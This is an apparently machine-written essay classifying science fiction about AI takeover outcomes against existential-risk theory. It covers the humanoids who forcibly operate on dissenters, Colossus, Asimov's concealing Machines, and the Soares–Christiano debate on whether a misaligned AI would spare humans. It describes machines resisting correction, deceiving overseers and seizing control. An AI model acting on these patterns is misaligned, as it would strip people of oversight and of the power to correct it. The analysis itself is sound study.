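# Science fiction about surviving advanced AI: captivity, servitude, simulation, uploading, alteration and torment

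## Outcomes short of extinction and how they are classified

An outcome short of extinction is a future in which people, or minds copied from people, survive but have permanently lost much of what they value. Much fiction about advanced AI ends this way, with machines that guard people, use them, house them in simulated worlds, copy their minds or remake them. Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is an unusually cruel example, in which a supercomputer called AM kills nearly everyone but keeps five people alive for more than a century to torture them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), by contrast, manufactured workers revolt and kill every human being but one.

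### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Philosophers who study large-scale risks have classified the same futures, and their terms make the stories easier to compare. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that even extinction needs careful definition. Humanity will die out sooner or later, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end can count as a catastrophe. The end of the human species also need not be a catastrophe if people evolve into something else, or if other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience take their place. Her best definition along these lines is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. By that standard, a story in which every human body dies while copied minds keep running on computers does not depict extinction, as long as the copies are sentient.

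Greaves then sets the definition aside as too narrow, because analysts of these risks worry at least as much about some futures in which humanity survives. One of her examples is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and leaves most future people with very poor lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined the broader concept of existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Stories with survivors fall under the second half of the definition, where the classification depends largely on whether the loss is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover. He classed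 a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, along with death and permanent severe brain injury, and gave permanent enslavement as another example. A machine that imprisoned the whole species permanently would therefore belong in the same class as one that killed it.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this threshold is needlessly high because it excludes disasters that would cause mass suffering without ending humanity. This is partly right, since Bostrom does exclude suffering from which humanity eventually recovers, however vast. But his examples of the prisoner and the slave show that he does not exclude suffering merely because people survive it.

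Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a successor stage with far greater powers. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where a stable world government prevents further human development. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a gradual, irreversible drift away from the things people value. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek, since the same sort of mistake in its goals might kill everyone or leave them living under its rule.

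Moore (2016), explaining these categories to general readers, uses Ellison's story to illustrate the shriek. The fit is loose, because AM's five prisoners never become posthuman in any way. Still, Moore draws the relevant distinction between a computer that destroys humanity outright and one that makes humanity miserable under its perpetual rule.

Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable. His later paper *Existential Risk* added the word "desirable" to the definition of existential risk, which now refers to humanity's "potential for desirable future development". This is hardest to decide when people end up content. Whether Huxley's citizens have lost anything depends on whether a good life requires more than contentment, and a reader who thinks it doesn't will struggle to see a catastrophe in the book.

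### Unrecoverable dystopia

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of world humanity would be locked into. It distinguishes extinction, which leaves no humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves humans without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Most stories about life under machines are dystopias rather than collapses, because the machines keep civilisation running.

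Ord also divided dystopias by who wants them. According to an EA Forum entry's summary of his scheme, nobody living under an undesired dystopia wants it, some of the people or other actors under an enforced one do, and most or all of those under a desired one do. A desired dystopia, though it sounds like a contradiction, is easier to picture if a ruler can change what its subjects want.

It is hard for a story to establish that a loss is unrecoverable, because the story ends without showing everything that happens afterwards. Greaves raises the same problem about real events. If a dictatorship armed with AI took over the world and looked certain to last, an observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but could not rule out that the dictatorship would fall within a generation. If the term requires that the future's value actually be lost, the observer could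 not know whether it applied until the end of history. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition by expected value, on which an event counts if it drastically lowers the value one could reasonably expect the future to have. She suggests that lost "potential", properly understood, means the same thing. A reader who finishes a book with humanity still captive can judge the ending the same way, by how good the prospects of escape look on the last page.

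Discussion of existential risk tends to return to extinction. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction remains the most striking form of existential risk and the easiest to grasp, before turning to the others. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, mentions "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as part of existential risk but then uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk. Novelists and film-makers have given these dystopian scenarios far more attention.

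### Scope, severity and s-risks

The definitions so far put a painless extinction and an eternity of torture in the same class. Separating them requires asking how bad an outcome is, and for whom. Bostrom proposed measuring any risk by its scope (how many it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each) and its probability. His grid plotted scope (personal, local or global) against intensity (endurable or terminal). *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the written version of a talk on risks of suffering, uses an extended version of this grid and calls the second axis severity.

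| Outcome | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | Personal: a small number of people | Terminal: death |
| Factory farming | Much wider than a crash, but confined to Earth | Worse than terminal: lives so bad that it would be better not to begin them |
| Human extinction | Everyone alive and all future generations | Crushing: the loss of everything valuable |
| An s-risk come true | Potentially sentient life throughout the universe | About as severe as factory farming: intense suffering as well as the loss of what is valuable |

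The claim that some outcomes are worse than death needs an argument. In the recorded talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel said that torture for the rest of one's life would probably be worse than dying in a crash, a comparison that most people find easy. Death takes away whatever good a life would have held, while torture adds suffering that anyone would want to avoid. If that holds for one person, it should hold for a population, and some outcomes would then be worse than extinction.

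Daniel defined an s-risk (the "s" is for suffering) as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition has since changed to compare it with the amount of suffering expected in the future anyway. Hardly any story meets either definition. AM's treatment of its prisoners is about as severe as anything in fiction, but there are only five of them. Ellison's story therefore shows an existential catastrophe, because humanity's future is gone, and the severity of an s-risk without the scope. Daniel opened his talk with a tormented upload from the television series *Black Mirror*, but said that the episode was not an s-risk. An s-risk would require many orders of magnitude more prisoners.

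Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and then qualified the claim. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, an s-risk would have come true. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might still say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, and so see no existential catastrophe. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would call it a disaster. Unrecoverable dystopia overlaps with both concepts. A dystopia spread across the galaxy and full of agony is an s-risk come true, while a comfortable one on a single planet, with every citizen sedated, is an existential catastrophe with very little suffering.

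A dispute over how bad extinction is underlies these classifications. Greaves notes that extinction looks enormously bad if one adds up the welfare of everyone who would have lived, but much less clearly so on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Views that put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness may not condemn extinction either. She adds that even people who hold such views are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Arguing that a world of miserable survivors would be bad therefore requires fewer contested premises than arguing that an empty world would be.

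Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both can be true if the worst s-risks make up a small part of the whole class, but neither claim is based on anything like a measured frequency.

### Six patterns and three questions

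None of these terms describes how people under the machines actually live. Six patterns recur in the fiction.

In protective captivity, a machine keeps people safe and takes away their power to choose otherwise. The standard case is Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), about robots who guard their owners from every possible harm. In servitude, the machine keeps people alive because their labour, bodies or brains are useful to it. In a simulated world, the inhabitants experience a computed environment as their surroundings, whether or not they know what it is. An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. Whoever controls the computer may be able to pause the mind, duplicate it or change the speed at which it lives. Alteration changes people's bodies, desires or feelings but not their circumstances. In torment, the machine makes people suffer, either because it wants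 them to, as AM does, or because their suffering helps it get something else.

One story can combine several of these outcomes, and the interesting cases tend to do so. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines draw power from human bodies and keep the people docile by occupying their minds with a simulated city, so the film shows both servitude and simulation. Stories about uploading often involve simulation too, because an uploaded mind has to experience something, and writers often place it in a simulated room.

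Three questions help distinguish stories that share a pattern. The first is why the machine keeps people alive. A machine whose goal is to protect people has no reason ever to stop, whereas one that needs their labour may lose interest once it has a more efficient substitute. The second is what the people have lost, which may be freedom, knowledge of where they are, or their own former wishes. Each answer depends on some view of what was worth having, which is the problem Bostrom met with his shrieks. The third is whether people can know what has happened to them, or leave, which decides whether the loss is permanent. Captives who understand their situation and can escape may be living through an endurable disaster, but those who cannot even suspect it are much closer to Ord's desired dystopia, because nobody is left to object.

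### Hopes and fears in 300 works

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, classify stories about AI differently, by what people want from the technology. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. A hope turns into its fear as people lose control of the machines.

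*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, sets out four pairs of hopes and fears about AI and surveys the British public on all eight. The hope of immortality, through medicine or other means, comes with the fear of inhumanity, that people who extend their lives will lose their identity and become more machine than human. The hope of ease, a life without drudgery, comes with the fear of obsolescence. The hope of gratification, from machines that meet every desire, comes with the fear of alienation, that people will come to prefer machines to one another. The hope of dominance, or power over others through AI, comes with the fear of an uprising.

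Immortality and inhumanity cover uploads and the bodily side of alteration well. Gratification and alienation cover simulated worlds people enter for pleasure, and perhaps a population altered until it is content, but they have little to do with a simulation whose inhabitants never chose it. Ease and obsolescence come close to protective captivity, where machines do everything and people sit idle, but they leave out the compulsion. Williamson's characters cannot go for a dangerous walk, which someone merely made redundant by a machine could still do. Servitude is almost the reverse of obsolescence, because the trouble is that the machine still needs people.

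The remaining category, uprising, describes how a machine comes to power in many of these stories. An uprising could lead to captivity, servitude, torment or extinction, and the category does not distinguish among them. Cave and Dihal were sorting hopes and fears about a technology, so they did not need to track what happened to the survivors in each plot. Their claim is also limited to Anglophone Western narratives, according to Cave and colleagues. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an article about the same research group, names "dominance vs subjugation" as one of the recurrent oppositions. "Subjugation" is closer to what the survivors undergo, but it has to cover conditions as different as those of Williamson's pampered householders and Ellison's five prisoners.

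## People kept under a machine's protection

A machine holds people in protective captivity only if it both looks after them and stops them from leaving. Two well-known stories nearly meet this definition and help to show its limits.

### Dependence and rule by threat

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), each person lives alone in a small underground room, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti is content there, but her son Kuno wants to see the surface. He gets out through an old ventilation shaft, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. The authorities then threaten him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, where they expect the air to kill him.

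That is certainly coercion, but the Machine has no goal of protecting anyone. People built it and a committee administers it, and over the generations its users have lost the strength and knowledge to live without it. In Forster's story they die because the Machine breaks down, whereas in protective captivity a working machine causes the trouble.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, fits this theme more closely. The American government hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer so that no human error can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, it launches missiles. In the film, it later detonates warheads in their silos to punish sabotage and promises the survivors an end to famine and disease.

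Colossus's makers built it to prevent war, and it does, but it rules by threat. People can still disobey, so it kills some of them to deter the rest. Its power depends on the missiles, so the scientists in the film secretly try to disarm them. A machine that was unable to hurt anyone would have to rule in some other way.

### The humanoids

Williamson imagined such a machine in "With Folded Hands". He wrote it soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, and later explained that he had worried that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously in the long run. His main character, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town. A rival shop opens, offering sleek black robots called humanoids that work for free. A central brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all of them, and their one Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm."

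The takeover is commercial and nonviolent, and customers invite the humanoids in. The humanoids do every job better than people do, so they replace the police and the bank tellers and put Underhill out of business.

The humanoids then begin to prohibit things, because almost anything a person does carries some risk and a humanoid can always do it more safely. They stop Underhill from driving his car, remove sharp tools from the house, and fit doors that only they can open. They also end scientific research, because laboratories are dangerous. Nobody forbids Underhill's daughter to play the violin, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as the humanoids do.

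The directive also covers people who are miserable under this regime, because unhappiness counts as a harm. The humanoids prevent suicide, and they make people who resist happy by operating on their brains, a treatment that also belongs with the stories of alteration. One patient is Underhill's lodger, Sledge, who invented the humanoids. He comes back from surgery cheerful, with no memory of having made them. The humanoids treat complaint as a symptom rather than a sign that something is wrong with their care. On the drive home, Underhill assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy, since any other answer would lead to the same surgery.

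People can't simply order the humanoids to stop, even though the directive includes the word "obey". The humanoids put guarding first whenever obeying would expose someone to harm, and an order to leave a person alone would leave that person unguarded. Nearly every order worth giving involves some risk, so they obey very few of them.

Sledge had also made it impossible to change the directive itself. His scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed life on his planet, and he feared that people would turn the humanoids into weapons too, so he built the central brain to prevent any human, himself included, from tampering with it. He and Underhill try to destroy it with a long-range beam and fail, because the safeguard against misuse also blocks people who want to correct a mistake.

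### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In one of his examples, a machine given the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers specify happiness instead, the machine might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

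Bostrom accepted that a machine this intelligent might well know what its makers meant. But its final goal is the one the programmers actually gave it, so understanding their intentions would not by itself give it a reason to act on them. The humanoids, for example, understand people well enough to recognise a feigned smile or a hidden grievance, and they use that understanding to guard people more thoroughly.

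The case fits Bostrom's definition well, but not perfectly. Sledge wanted to protect people from themselves after watching them destroy his world, and the humanoids do that. But he also cared about freedom and left it out of the directive. A machine following a directive that names only one good thing will trade away any amount of the others for a little more of that one.

The two accounts also differ on why nobody can repair the error. Sledge deliberately made his machine incorruptible. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would tend to resist changes to its goals even if nobody designed it to, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. If Bostrom is right, the machine in Williamson's story would probably have resisted repair even without Sledge's design.

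### Three kinder regimes

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published in the same magazine in 1950, describes a comparable loss of power that may be a good thing. In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world's economy. When small inefficiencies appear, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, who works out that the Machines are making these errors on purpose. Asimov's robots obey the First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or to allow harm through inaction, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Because of the errors, members of a movement against the Machines keep losing influential posts. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since humanity's future had always been determined by economic forces, the climate and war rather than by humanity itself.

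Asimov's First Law is very close to Williamson's directive, but the outcomes are very different. Williamson's humanoids guard each person against every harm, while Asimov's Machines accept a small harm, such as a manager's demotion, to avoid a large one. The Machines also conceal what they are doing, because people would be unhappy to learn that they were no longer in charge. Life under the Machines is much gentler as a result, but hardly anyone in the story is in a position to object to it.

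The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) begins with the kind of dependence Forster described. Robots aboard a starship have carried, fed and entertained people for seven centuries, until the passengers can barely stand. Their captivity becomes apparent only when a plant shows that Earth is habitable again and the captain tries to go home. The autopilot refuses because a corporate executive, believing that the planet was past saving, had secretly ordered it centuries earlier never to return. The order was reasonable at the time, but nobody revised it. Unlike the humanoids, the autopilot has a manual switch, and the captain gets to his feet and uses it.

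In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and habitats of a vast, prosperous civilisation. No human could overpower a Mind, but the Minds let citizens take up sports that can kill them, remodel their bodies, and leave the Culture, as whole factions have done. In Banks's novella "The State of the Art", Linter chooses to stay on Earth in the 1970s and gives up his bodily enhancements. The ship's Mind grants his wish, which Jack Williamson's humanoids would have refused, and he dies in a street attack.

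### The goal, the power and the exit

Most of the misery in Williamson's story would disappear if Sledge had written a wiser directive, one that let people drive, climb and play the violin even if they did so badly. The humanoids' goal therefore explains much of what is wrong with life under them. But the goal can't explain everything that people object to, because Asimov's Machines have a far better one and Byerley is still appalled.

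The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends a view that would justify Byerley. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that with luck, computers might keep people as pets. Sparrow draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as having no master. A slave whose owner never interferes is still a slave, because the owner could interfere at any time. For the same reason, the pets of kind owners are still pets, and Sparrow does not think humanity should accept that status. He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all, not just how to make the result friendly.

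On this view, the Culture's citizens are unfree too, however pleasant their lives. Some readers will see that as a reason to reject it. The view does provide an answer to Calvin, because a drought, having no will, cannot be anyone's master. But a farmer starving in a drought may find little comfort in that distinction, and might well prefer a Machine that prevented droughts.

An exit would make an important difference. If Sledge's directive stayed the same but any family could move to a planet where the humanoids never go, Underhill's town would be like an overbearing nursing home. It would still be a bad place to live, but not a catastrophe for humanity, even though the humanoids' goal would be just as crude and nobody in the town could overrule them.

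Linter's freedom to leave is insecure, though, because it depends on the Minds' permission, and nobody could stop them from withdrawing it. This suggests that the loss of power is a more basic wrong than a bad goal, at least for anyone worried about permanent loss. A bad goal determines how badly people live, but they go on living that way for ever because they have lost the power to correct the goal or get away from it.

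### Would an indifferent machine spare anyone?

Unlike the machines described so far, those in Brian Aldiss's story "Neanderthal Planet" have no instructions to look after people's welfare. They find human beings primitive and dull, and keep the remaining 19,940 on a reserve, ignoring them unless someone wanders out. Researchers have argued at length about whether anything like this could happen. The best-known exchange was in 2023, between Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

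In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them. His first premise is that more resources help with almost any goal. The living things on Earth contain a good deal of energy, and although the Sun has vastly more, the AI can take both. It has a reason to consume the biosphere as long as it gains more energy than it uses in the process. And if it encloses the Sun to capture the light, the Earth freezes, and people die even if the AI never touches them.

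Christiano replies underneath that one has to ask how much the AI would gain from killing everyone. He guesses that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year, a minuscule loss over the lifetime of the universe.

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He says killing them would be easier than monitoring clever opponents who are trying to evade the monitoring. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might need to kill a great many people to win a conflict, but he thinks guarding against humanity would again take a negligible share of a very powerful AI's resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

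That may be right about the cost, but if machines watch every person closely enough to ensure that nobody builds a competitor, the survivors live much as Underhill does under the humanoids, which also closed the laboratories.

Soares argues that a capable enough AI would trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. People likewise keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses that remain are there because some people like them.

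Christiano thinks this last point supports his view. If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight liking for them would outweigh everything else in the argument. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on many things, including the environment and the welfare of creatures that can do nothing for them in return. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would care about people even slightly.

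Soares replied that he had meant only to show what follows from complete indifference. In the post, he had also stated his view that making an AI care slightly about people would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but he had not argued for it. On the resource argument, Christiano seems to have the stronger position. The argument shows that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, but not how likely an AI is to have no concern for them.

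### What slight care would look like

The two men took up that question in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano argues from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Their preferences are messy and varied, and include some willingness to respect what weaker creatures want. He thinks it would be odd to be very confident that AI systems will have a million times less of that willingness, particularly since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind. He acknowledges that one example is weak evidence, but he sees no stronger evidence on the other side.

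Soares doubts that people have the preference in question. They care about animals, but they would also like to change them. Conservationists with unlimited power might well end the suffering of wild animals, and the result would be rather unlike the nature they set out to preserve. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might similarly build an improved version and let the originals go. It might also grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful would survive, which would be another case of perverse instantiation, even though the AI's original goal was kind.

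Christiano replies that an ordinarily decent helper would notice that the creatures hated its help and would try something else. Respecting people's preferences usually includes respecting their wish to run their own lives. Soares thinks people lack consistent preferences, so they might agree to each step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. During the discussion he moved slightly from expecting an unfriendly AI just to kill existing people towards thinking it might keep them and warp them in a direction it preferred.

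Another participant asked why training that can leave a trace of kindness in an AI couldn't also leave a trace of cruelty, such as a taste for exercising arbitrary power or for watching enemies suffer. Someone who expects both, the participant argued, might reasonably prefer extinction. Christiano agreed that an AI could well care about people in ways that conflict with their own wishes, and said he was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

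*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical reason to treat surviving humans badly, because it would have no use for them. Factory-farmed animals, by contrast, suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something useful from them. The argument removes exploitation as a motive for mistreatment, but it doesn't rule out cruelty or the wrong kind of care.

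Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, where a few days' advantage could decide which one gets the resources, so each would have a strong reason not to slow down for the sake of human beings. He also thought a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying was practically as alarming as a 95 per cent chance.

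### The argument since 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that we can't infer a superintelligence would spare humanity just because it would have to give up very little. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to let that much through, he wrote, is like asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18, and Arnault would say no. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity will be saved just because the sacrifice is small. It works less well against Christiano, who also relies on the superintelligence having a slight wish to help. Arnault turns down strangers, but he could still spend far more than $77.18 on people he has a particular reason to care about.

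Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection about the wrong kind of care in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. The AI might impose the values of the 2020s on humanity for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. It might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulated environment, where the first to master the system would become permanent dictators. They offer these as examples, not predictions, to argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target and that a near miss could be terrible.

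The list shows how many bad versions there are, but not how probable they are compared with the good ones. A critic who holds Christiano's position can reply that ordinary human decency avoids every item on the list, and that AI systems learn from an enormous record of human decency. The two sides mainly disagree about how far such training carries over to a machine with unlimited options, and neither has evidence that would settle it.

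The supplement also considers whether an AI would keep people as specimens. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI could investigate the world without anything like curiosity, much as a chess program wins without a will to win, and that an AI that did value fascination would probably have better sources of it than human beings. The supplement still treats all these scenarios as marginal. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes the death of everyone as "overwhelmingly more likely", though it adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty. Soares took a similar position on the podcast Clearer Thinking in October 2025, describing human deaths as a side effect of the machine's indifference.

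Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate on the other side in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25 per cent. Keeping people physically alive would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and keeping them only as uploads perhaps a trillionth. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to use resources this way, either because it cared slightly about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate it.

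A small motive might not be enough, because the AI could be impatient or locked in an industrial race with others, or it could never get round to so minor a project. Allowing for such cases, Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive exists and suffices at around 70 per cent. Even if it does suffice, the AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Many of the deaths he expects would happen during the takeover, when killing people may help the AI to win, and would have little to do with indifference.

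One reader of the notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This reader argued that if developers had failed badly enough to allow a takeover, any concern for people left after training would most likely be satisfied by crude simulated humans who praise the machine around the clock. In 2026, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* returned to Greenblatt's approach. A reply to Greenblatt's estimate puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 per cent, partly because a misaligned AI might not weigh drawbacks as calmly as the argument for mercy requires. These percentages are personal judgements that nobody has the data to calculate, and they are useful mainly for showing which step each person doubts.

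They also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt includes anyone the AI has uploaded against their will, or changed so drastically without their informed consent that they have become someone very different. By that standard, Sledge has died, even though he comes home from surgery cheerful and in excellent health.

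## People kept because they are useful to machines

Servitude differs from protective captivity in that the machine keeps people for their usefulness. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen to someone who stopped being useful. Williamson's humanoids would look after an invalid as attentively as anyone else. A person in servitude would stand to lose more than an ordinary employee's wage, because the machine would have no other reason to keep them alive.

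Taking orders from a computer is not enough to make someone a servant of it. Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a novel he put online, opens in a North Carolina fast-food restaurant owned by a company called Burger-G. The company commissions a program, Manna, to replace its managers, and the program tells the staff what to do through headsets. They obey a machine all day, but their work serves the company's goals of cleaner restaurants and fewer mistakes rather than any goal of the machine's, and anyone who hates the job can resign. Resigning becomes less of an escape as shops, building sites and hospitals install similar systems and those systems begin to communicate with one another. Even so, human beings own the software and could switch it off. If nobody could, and the software kept the staff alive only to pursue some goal of its own, they would be in servitude.

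### The argument from usefulness

Stories about servitude usually rely on an argument that none of their characters state. The machine needs something, and people are, and will remain, the most efficient source of it. A machine that thinks sensibly about its own interests will therefore keep people alive.

A machine that keeps people because they are useful has a reason to keep only as many as it needs, in whatever condition yields the most for the fewest resources. In the same way, a dairy farmer has a reason to keep cows, but no reason to keep every cow or let any of them grow old.

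A machine would keep people for their usefulness only if they were worth more to it alive than whatever it could make with the food, land and energy they use. Soares grants, in his case for expecting extinction, that the machine needs something. But a need for resources also gives it a reason to take the farmland that feeds people, or to use their bodies as material.

People also have to offer something the machines can use. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, as rebellious robots surround the factory, the company's financial expert, Busman, runs out to buy everybody's lives with the half billion in the till. He dies on the electric fence, but the robots probably would have had no use for the money anyway.

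### The human battery

In *The Matrix*, people at war with the machines blackened the sky to cut off their solar power, so the machines turned to human bodies for energy. They grow people in pods and feed them the liquefied dead. Morpheus, a rebel leader, claims that each body gives off more than 25,000 BTUs of heat and more electricity than a 120-volt battery, and that the machines combine this with "a form of fusion" to get all the energy they will ever need.

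A BTU is a unit of heat equal to about 1,055 joules. Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce 25,000 of them. If he means a day, the figure is about three times too high for a normal diet, because nobody can keep giving off more energy than they eat. Eating 2,000 kilocalories a day provides about 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 watts, about the power of an incandescent light bulb. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* (Wheeler, 2017) quotes an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or 73 to 122 watts.

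Almost all of this leaves a resting body as heat, and heat at such a low temperature is a very poor source of electricity. A heat engine works by letting heat flow from something warm to something cooler, and thermodynamics limits the share it can convert. The limit is the difference between the two temperatures divided by the higher one, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C (310 kelvin) in surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), that is 17/310, or about 5.5 per cent. A perfect engine would get roughly 5 watts from each person, and a real engine would get less. The film's sunless Earth might be colder, but even at freezing point the limit is only about 12 watts.

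The machines would do better to burn the food. A power station that converted 40 per cent of the heat into electricity would get about 39 watts from the same 2,000 kilocalories, and it wouldn't need pods, a simulated world or agents to hunt down rebels. If the machines insisted on using animals, Wheeler suggests cows, which eat vegetation and don't revolt.

The machines would also have to grow the captives' food, and because the sky is black, they would need fusion power to light the crops. Lazzerruss, a contributor to a question-and-answer site about science fiction, calls it absurd to turn fusion power into light, light into sugar and sugar into people in order to collect their heat. Crops store at most a few per cent of the light they receive as food, so the machines would spend thousands of watts on each captive to recover about five watts. Feeding the liquefied dead to the living wouldn't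 solve the problem either, because a human body contains roughly two months' food for another adult, and the dead person had been eating for years.

Even using billions of people would not make the plan worthwhile. *Why the 'Matrix Movie' is unrealistic*, a discussion on a physics forum, calculates that 6 billion people giving off 100 watts each would supply 600 gigawatts if the machines could use all the heat. At 5 watts each, they would supply 30 gigawatts, about as much as thirty large nuclear reactors. Machines that already have fusion could presumably build that many more reactors instead.

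Wheeler accepts that people make terrible generators, but thinks the machines may have had another motive. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), they delete any program that has no purpose. He speculates that the same law applied to the defeated humans, and that many machines opposed a massacre. Generating a little electricity would give every prisoner, however unskilled, a purpose and therefore a legal excuse for staying alive. *lana wachowski is doing a new matrix movie*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes instead that the machines are following a crude early instruction to always maintain a large human population.

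Both proposals explain the pods, but neither says people are kept because they are useful. In Wheeler's account, people survive because some machines didn't want to kill them, and the electricity is a pretext. In the other, they survive because somebody gave a machine a badly written goal, so their situation is close to Underhill's in "With Folded Hands".

### Brains as processors

Another way to repair the argument is to change what people supply. In Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", the narrator comes to believe that everyone is hanging somewhere, plugged in, while a computer the size of the world uses most of their brains and leaves them a small fraction to dream with. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*, a guide to the film's spin-off stories, quotes his description of people as processors or "just cheap memory chips".

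Many fans believe that this was the film's original idea, and that the studio made the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed it, change it because audiences wouldn't understand. The evidence for this is thin. Screen Rant reports that the Wachowskis mentioned having had "a different idea" in a DVD commentary, but uses Gaiman's story to explain what it might have been. Game Rant assumes the plan changed but calls the studio's part in it a rumour. Slaughter Free America's *Animals in The Matrix* looks for support for the belief and finds none. Gaiman read the script before he wrote "Goliath", according to *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, a blog post about the story, but that doesn't show where he got the idea of the processors.

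Viewers could also think of the idea on their own. Jim F. (1999), in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, a mailing-list message from about ten days after the film opened, replies to Jason Plog, who had already done so. Plog didn't claim to know of an earlier script. He called his version a "protective rewriting" of a film whose batteries had bothered him. The claim that the processors came first is a rumour unless someone produces a draft of the script that includes them.

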